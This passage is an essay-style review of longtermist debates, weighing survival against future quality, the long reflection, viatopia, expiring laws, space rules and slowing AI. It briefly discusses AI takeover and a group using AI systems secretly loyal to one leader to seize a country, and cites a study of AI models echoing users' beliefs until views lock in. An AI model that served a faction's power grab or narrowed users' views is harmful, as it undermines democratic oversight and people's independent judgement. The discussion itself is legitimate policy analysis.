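Now suppose that only half of the possible societies are careful enough to find out whether settling space would be good, and the rest settle it regardless. Settlement would be good in 80% of the careful societies but only 20% of the careless ones. The careful societies are worth 0.8 on average, because they stay at home when settlement would be bad. The careless ones are worth 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. The overall average is 0.1. If nobody had the option to stay at home, the average would be 0, so the option adds only 0.1 instead of 0.5.

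Gloor gives option value some weight because later generations will know more about the world and may still have risks of terrible outcomes to reduce after long reflection. He thinks this makes preventing extinction considerably more important, but not overwhelmingly so for someone who considers it unlikely that creating happiness matters as much as preventing suffering.

The value of an option also depends on who holds it. A person who keeps her own options open can expect to use them roughly as she would wish, but humanity may choose very differently from how she would. One reader of the post imagined machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips and first reflect for a long time on whether to make them green or blue, which would reassure no one but the machines.

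MacAskill has a different reason to doubt that survival is all that counts. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth will stay habitable. If none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. That leaves roughly a 25% chance that no one would settle it. Preventing human extinction therefore mostly affects who will control this region, and the value of preventing it depends on whether humans would use the region better than another species or aliens would.

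These objections apply to option value as an argument for preventing extinction. As another reader pointed out, they don't show that keeping options open is a bad idea in general. If anything, they are more reason to prevent lock-in directly, since people can survive and still lose the power to correct their mistakes.

### Whether lock-in is possible or near

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes lock-in this century as reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill also expects events this century to resolve about a third of the current uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. These are personal judgements, and some people who share them admit that the case is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, conceded on his blog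 Cold Takes that his main discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy".

*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Crooked Timber, 2022) calls it contentious that society is unusually easy to shape now, that people can shape its future values, and that early flexibility gives way to rigidity. A common objection is that the effects of our actions will eventually fade, as nearly all such effects have in the past. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. The comparison shows that constant change can end, but it doesn't show that history works the same way.

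Hanson objects that immortality doesn't produce stable values, because firms, cities and nations can live almost indefinitely and their values change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but it consistently degrades. He also argues that immortality doesn't lead to a takeover, since it is easy to imagine immortal beings competing with one another. He thinks MacAskill's account requires one AI system to become far more powerful than everyone else very quickly, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

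MacAskill's best reply to the point about rot is that firms and software have never had an uncorrupted original that could check the current version. But the original would have to judge situations that its makers never imagined, and the checks would be only as reliable as the people or machines that carried them out. If Hanson is right that some decay always remains, a regime belongs in the third row of the table. It could not last for ever, but it might last for many thousands of years. If it divided up space before it fell, its fall might not reverse the division.

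Values could also become entrenched without a dictator. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which AI models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn from the people they have influenced. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its opinion is partly based on theirs, so they count the same evidence more than once.

In their mathematical model, one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps receiving new evidence about it. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group never settles on the truth if

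(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to make confidence grow faster than new evidence can correct it. At exactly 0.1, the AI adds up 100 opinions at a tenth of their strength, so its own opinion is ten times as strong as one person's. Each person then takes in a tenth of that, which equals the confidence they started with. The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger.

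Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people with opinions on four controversial topics, including population decline. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that was in fact summarising their own views, and on every topic they converged on a position near one extreme. The convergence may partly reflect how that model responds to instructions, so it is weak evidence about humans.

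Their data on real users, about 167,000 people who used a ChatGPT site over a year, are mixed. The range of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages narrowed over time in conversations with GPT-4 but widened in conversations with the cheaper GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates that the researchers could test. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary and don't know what caused the drops. People who write about a narrower range of ideas can still change their minds, so the data show at most an early sign of lock-in.

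## Long-term plans while ethics is unsolved

If values could become permanent this century, people have to choose what to work on before philosophers agree about ethics. They can try to make sure humanity survives, or try to improve its future if it does. Which does more good depends on how close a surviving civilisation would come to the best feasible future, and therefore on whether only a narrow range of futures would be nearly that good.

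### Survival times quality

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) compares the two with a simple model. The value of the long-run future is roughly the chance that humanity survives this century, times the chance that it survives later centuries, times the expected value of the future if it does both. The model assumes that nobody alive today can affect the middle factor. That factor then changes the value of every option in the same proportion, so we can leave it out of comparisons:

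*V = S × F*.

Here *S* is the chance of surviving this century and *F* is the expected value of the future given survival, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. Any catastrophe that locks in a future with a value within 0.001 of 0 counts as not surviving, even if some people live through it.

Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, which MacAskill describes as close to his own views. The future is then worth 8 points out of 100. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 points. Making every surviving future a best feasible one would instead raise it from 8 to 80, a gain of 72 points rather than 2. Even raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of extinction.

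Someone with an easygoing view might agree that the chance of survival (*S*) is 80% but put the quality of a surviving future (*F*) at 90%. On those estimates, perfecting survival would add 18 points and perfecting quality only 8. In general, perfecting quality gains *S* × (1 − *F*) and perfecting survival gains *F* × (1 − *S*), so perfecting quality gains more exactly when *F* is lower than *S*.

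| Chance of survival | Quality given survival | Points gained from perfect survival | Points gained from perfect quality | Ratio of quality to survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 18 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |

Nobody can perfect either one, but the ratios stay the same if each kind of work closes an equal fraction of its gap. At 80% and 10%, work on survival is therefore better only if it closes more than 36 times as large a fraction of its gap as the other work does.

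Work on survival may well be faster than work on the quality of the future. A single country can build bunkers or stockpile protective equipment, whereas rules about digital beings or distant galaxies usually need many governments to agree, and people who profit from owning AI systems may resist such rules. Work on quality could also come too late if AGI arrives within about three years. But work against AI takeover looked almost hopeless a decade ago, even to Forethought's writers, and it now employs people at dozens of organisations.

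Survival also attracts more support. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that each American would pay about $10,000, and all Americans together over $3 trillion, to cut by 0.1 percentage points the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone. Hardly anyone would pay to have distant galaxies used well. This lack of interest makes each extra researcher on the quality of the future more valuable, but it also suggests that progress will be slow, since few people are ready to act on what the researchers find.

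Forethought guesses that the problem of quality is about 100 times as large as the problem of survival, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times as hard to make progress on. If neglect and difficulty cancel out, quality is far ahead, but Forethought concludes only that the two are at least roughly comparable. With the easygoing figures, the same cancellation would put survival ahead by about two to one.

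Multiplying survival by quality also assumes that the two are independent, but worlds that need saving may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a quality of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a quality of 1%. Average quality is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and the expected quality of the future they saved is only 1.9%.

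A reader of *Against Maxipok* objected to the line between the two categories, and thought a permanent mistake that loses more than 90% of the future's value should itself count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the quality figure of 10% means a one in ten chance of a best feasible future and a nine in ten chance of one worth almost nothing. If we reclassify the worthless futures as failures to survive, survival falls to 8% and quality rises to 100%. All the possible gain then lies in survival, though people would still have to prevent the same mistakes. Forethought accepts that when likely futures are all either extremely good or nearly worthless, preventing existential catastrophe is the only thing that matters.

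The model's last assumption is that *F* is positive. If someone gives suffering so much weight that they put *F* at −5%, making survival certain lowers the future's value from −4 points to −5, and only work on quality can help.

### What each plan needs to know

Some long-term plans need far more agreement than others. Most people want humanity to survive, whatever else they value. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, suggested asking whether any way of improving the future has equally wide moral support.

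The most demanding plan is to describe an ideal society and aim at it. Forethought's essay on viatopia points out that philosophers and novelists since Plato have described utopias that now look dystopian. People in every generation felt sure they knew what a perfect society would be like, and their descendants found their mistakes obvious.

Piecemeal reform needs the least agreement. Reformers deal with the most urgent problems one by one, without any picture of where society should end up. Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar idea protopianism. Reformers can get stuck where every single step looks worse, and MacAskill thinks the approach gives too little guidance if AI brings many huge problems at once. For example, people might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain time to become wiser.

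| Plan | What people need to know about value at the start | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Described ideal | what a near-best future contains | the ideal is wrong |
| Piecemeal reform | which present problems are worst | a quick gain rules out something better |
| Long reflection | what counts as sound reflection | the reflection never ends, or people think badly |
| Viatopia | which conditions help on nearly every moral view | the conditions favour some views over others |

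Piecemeal reformers and people aiming for viatopia both want more wealth, knowledge and safety, but they could still disagree about what to do. If a company offered to end world poverty in return for permanent ownership of the asteroids, a piecemeal reformer might accept, but someone aiming for viatopia would insist on a lease to keep options open.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill proposed the long reflection so that nobody would have to choose an ideal now. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea. In 2018 MacAskill imagined a civilisation with far better technology than ours and almost no risk of extinction. Perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable before they settled the stars. They would commit only to things that seem good on almost any view, such as greater knowledge and empathy. AI systems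 could supply arguments, but humans would judge them, at least at first. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it.

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, lists proposed lengths for a long reflection, from Ord's centuries or more to Dai's thousands or millions of years. MacAskill suggested perhaps a million. Even a million-year delay would use up only one hundred-millionth of the time left before stars stop burning, which is about a hundred trillion years.

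The greater cost is the risk that the reflection itself goes permanently wrong. Suppose it would double the expected quality of the future from 10% to 20%, but has a chance *q* of ending in a future worth nothing. It is worth doing if

0.2 × (1 − *q*) > 0.1,

which means that *q* must be below 50%. On an easygoing view, reflection might raise quality only from 90% to 95%, and *q* would have to be below about 5%. Someone who thinks most futures are already close to the best should therefore be much less willing to try it.

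### The power to hold everyone back

Hanson thinks the risk is high, and the discussion thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his argument at length. He argues that hard-to-reverse changes are common because many people's small choices add up over a few decades. Stopping all such changes for centuries would take a real world government and much stronger coordination than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic. People who grew up under that government would get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

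Suppose ten blocs of countries must all agree before the reflection can end, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that it ends is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Reversing the default, so that the reflection ends unless all ten vote to renew it, would avoid this problem but could end the reflection too early. If each bloc had only a 20% chance of voting for renewal, the reflection would almost certainly end at the first vote, perhaps long before anyone had learned much. A government with the power to enforce the pause might also ignore the vote.

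One participant in the thread replied that a long reflection could allow many changes that are hard to undo and forbid only those that are impossible to undo. It would forbid launching self-copying probes towards other galaxies but allow a new religion or a new kind of city. Another participant answered that hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible if we ignore how hard a change is to reverse. Even so, banning a few kinds of launch would take much less power than banning social change.

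It would still have to withstand strong temptations. One example from the thread is ageing. Governments could hardly fund Alzheimer's research and then spend thousands of years forbidding everything that lets people live past 120, until philosophers had decided whether an ageless society was a good idea.

Defenders also point out that most human societies changed very little from one century to the next, so people may tolerate a static world better than Hanson expects. But this makes his other worry more serious, since people who are comfortable with a pause have little reason to end it. Timing is also a problem, because if AGI arrives this century, humanity will face many of its irreversible choices before it is safe enough to begin a long reflection.

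### Whether people would think well

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) doubts that people could remove the great risks before making any momentous decisions, or sustain such a society for 10,000 years without harming its members or the environment. Stocker also suspects that moral philosophy has to develop from real situations, and questions whether there is a single best future to find.

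MacAskill's proposal for a long reflection doesn't require everyone to agree on one ethical view. In 2018 he accepted that the reflection might end in a compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and much of the rest to bliss. In the version in *What We Owe the Future*, people would learn from experience as well as discussion. Different societies would try different ways of life, and fairly free migration would show which of them people prefer.

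A long pause might nevertheless make people worse at thinking. Firms that misunderstand their customers lose money, and armies that misjudge their enemies lose battles. If a pause removed such pressures, false beliefs could spread because they were pleasant or because doubters lost their friends. If the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, so they would have more reason to favour moral arguments that entitled them to a larger share. Migration would be a poor check on these problems. A society might be pleasant because it lived off its neighbours, and a rule against any country becoming too powerful could force the most attractive countries to turn newcomers away.

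This is a strong objection to freezing the economy, but people could reflect on ethics without freezing it. The sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, according to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), so the economy could grow enormously within the solar system. Competition also tests practical beliefs better than moral ones, since slave-owning societies won wars and grew rich for thousands of years. But growth on the scale of the solar system would be dangerous, because whoever captured most of the sun's energy first could dominate everyone else.

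*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans themselves aren't safe enough to build or oversee powerful AI, and that this would remain a problem however long they had to think.

### Whether viatopia is neutral

*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill 2026) defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible viatopia among several. Another is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue different ideals and people are free to leave them. With survival at 80% and quality at 10%, our society is worth 0.08, well below the threshold of 0.5. With quality at 90%, it is worth 0.72, so someone with an easygoing view could conclude that we already live in a viatopia, provided later centuries are safe.

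To say what a viatopia would contain, Forethought borrows from Rawls, who used the term *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. The essay proposes some *societal primary goods*, which would help a society whatever future its members prefer:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological ability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
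- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

It adds conditions that would help a society choose well. Many futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win out over time, and the arrangements should be hard to overturn. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

Viatopia avoids part of Hanson's objection. With help from superintelligent AI, people might finish the necessary reflection quickly, so nobody would have to keep the world unchanged for millennia. But someone must still stop people from closing off futures or overturning the arrangements, which requires enough power to do so. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill compares the task to the American Constitutional Convention. The aim is to set up a process that leaves room for experiment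 and keeps the outcome open, though, as with the convention, much depends on who takes part.

The list is also less neutral than it looks. Suppose a society has a 90% chance of using its technology to create good things and a 10% chance of using it to create an equal amount of bad things. If bad things count four times as much as good ones, each unit of technological ability is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If they count ten times as much, it is worth 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, and more technology makes the future worse. Both weights are within MacAskill's rough estimate. Someone who gives suffering a heavy weight also has reason to close off the worst futures immediately, even if that rules out some good ones. A believer who is certain of a revealed truth may see no merit in encouraging everyone to question it.

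One reader of the essay proposed that well-regulated competitive markets might be all the viatopia we need. Ord replied that the economic theorem behind this idea guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. That could be true of a world where one person has everything and eight billion are miserable. Whether the result is good depends on how wealth should be shared, which is a moral question.

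Dai objected to the condition that better arguments should win, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. His call for a better understanding of philosophical reasoning therefore applies to viatopia too, and he added that the answer would have to convince everyone. Another reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia.

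In some cases they probably are. A society at risk of nuclear war is in a bad position on almost every view, and we can know this without knowing what the best future contains. Mathers's question is harder to answer for less obvious conditions. To judge whether a society is worth half as much as the best future, we need to estimate where it is heading and how good that would be, and judging how good it would be is the original problem.

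### Laws that expire

Forethought lists measures that people could begin now, although MacAskill warns that many may be misguided or even harmful. The review *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls his arguments "surprisingly robust" but doubts that many of the measures would have the effect he wants.

One option is to give major new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, an international project to build the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill suggests the same approach for the rights of AI systems and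 the ownership of space.

It is hard to choose how long laws should last before they expire. If AI systems think a hundred times as fast as people, a 20-year law would last through 2,000 years of their thought, so MacAskill suggests that some laws could expire after a certain amount of computing instead. Expiry also endangers good laws. If each renewal has a 98% chance of passing, a law has only a 36% chance of surviving 50 renewals. People who believe in inviolable rights would refuse to let a ban on slavery lapse every 19 years. Exempting such laws would meet their objection, but somebody would have to decide which rights qualify.

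### Rules for space

Forethought suggests delaying large-scale space settlement so that space doesn't go to whoever gets there first, perhaps through a rule that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Another option is a new treaty clause forbidding travel beyond the solar system without international agreement. Few people care about this yet, so the clause might meet little resistance, but governments also may not take it seriously until shortly before they need it.

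Someone who thinks that the first person to use an unclaimed thing comes to own it would reject the rule as a kind of theft. Environmentalists who want other worlds left alone, and people who fear that settlement would spread suffering, might find a delay too weak and want a permanent ban. A total utilitarian could accept the delay, since it loses so little value, but not a veto that might keep the galaxies empty forever.

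### Spreading power

A small group could use advanced AI to seize a country if the systems were loyal to the group's leader, openly or secretly, or if nobody else had systems as good. Forethought recommends training military AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying it from several suppliers, and having several branches of government oversee it. MacAskill would also prefer a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence together. If each of five democracies had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five becoming authoritarian would be about 0.03%. But the same technology would strain all five at once, so the real chance must be higher.

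MacAskill told Wiblin that many people who worry about extinction favour concentrated power, because a single strong authority could stop everyone else from building dangerous weapons or AI. Suppose such an authority would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 95% but lower the quality of the future by five percentage points. If quality would otherwise be 10%, the future's expected value falls from 0.08 to about 0.05. If it would otherwise be 90%, the expected value rises from 0.72 to 0.81. Concentrating power can therefore be worthwhile on an easygoing view but not on a fussy one. Someone certain which moral theory is right might also welcome it, if the right person ruled.

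### AI that helps people deliberate

AI systems could check facts, make forecasts, advise politicians and help governments negotiate. An independent agency could rate them by whether they leave their users better informed. In a February 2026 interview that 80,000 Hours published, MacAskill said that an AI asked about an ethical dilemma should help the person reflect on their values. He thought it would currently be a mistake for an AI to announce that Kant's theory is true.

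Forethought suggests that a good way of reasoning about ethics is easier to find than the right moral view, because people can use a somewhat mistaken method to correct its own errors, but will usually want to keep somewhat mistaken values. However, MacAskill expects AI companies to prefer models that give predictable, uncontroversial answers.

People who believe moral knowledge comes from scripture or tradition could see an AI that encourages reflection as an opponent of their faith. Others think a moral decision has little worth if a person reaches it with an AI's help.

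### A slower pace

Slowing AI development would postpone many irreversible decisions at once. MacAskill favours slowing or even pausing once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, because he thinks progress will be fastest and most dangerous then. By that point, people could also study systems only one generation behind the most dangerous ones. He opposed an immediate pause on training more capable models, because it would let developers who take safety less seriously catch up with the leaders.

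Countries would be tempted to cheat on any agreement, but Forethought replies that rivals would probably find out and respond, so each country would have a reason to keep its word. Sharing may also be in the leader's interest. A guaranteed 80% of a vast fortune is much more useful to a country than an 80% chance of all of it, unless the country values wealth in direct proportion to its amount, as linear views value resources. Some ways of slowing down are at odds with spreading power, because a single country or project with a long lead has time to wait but could also use its lead to rule.

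People who care mainly about those alive today have the strongest reason to oppose delay. About 60 million people die every year, and if AI could have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay would result in the deaths of 0.75% of the 8 billion people now living. Even someone who gave no weight to future generations should accept that delay if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points.
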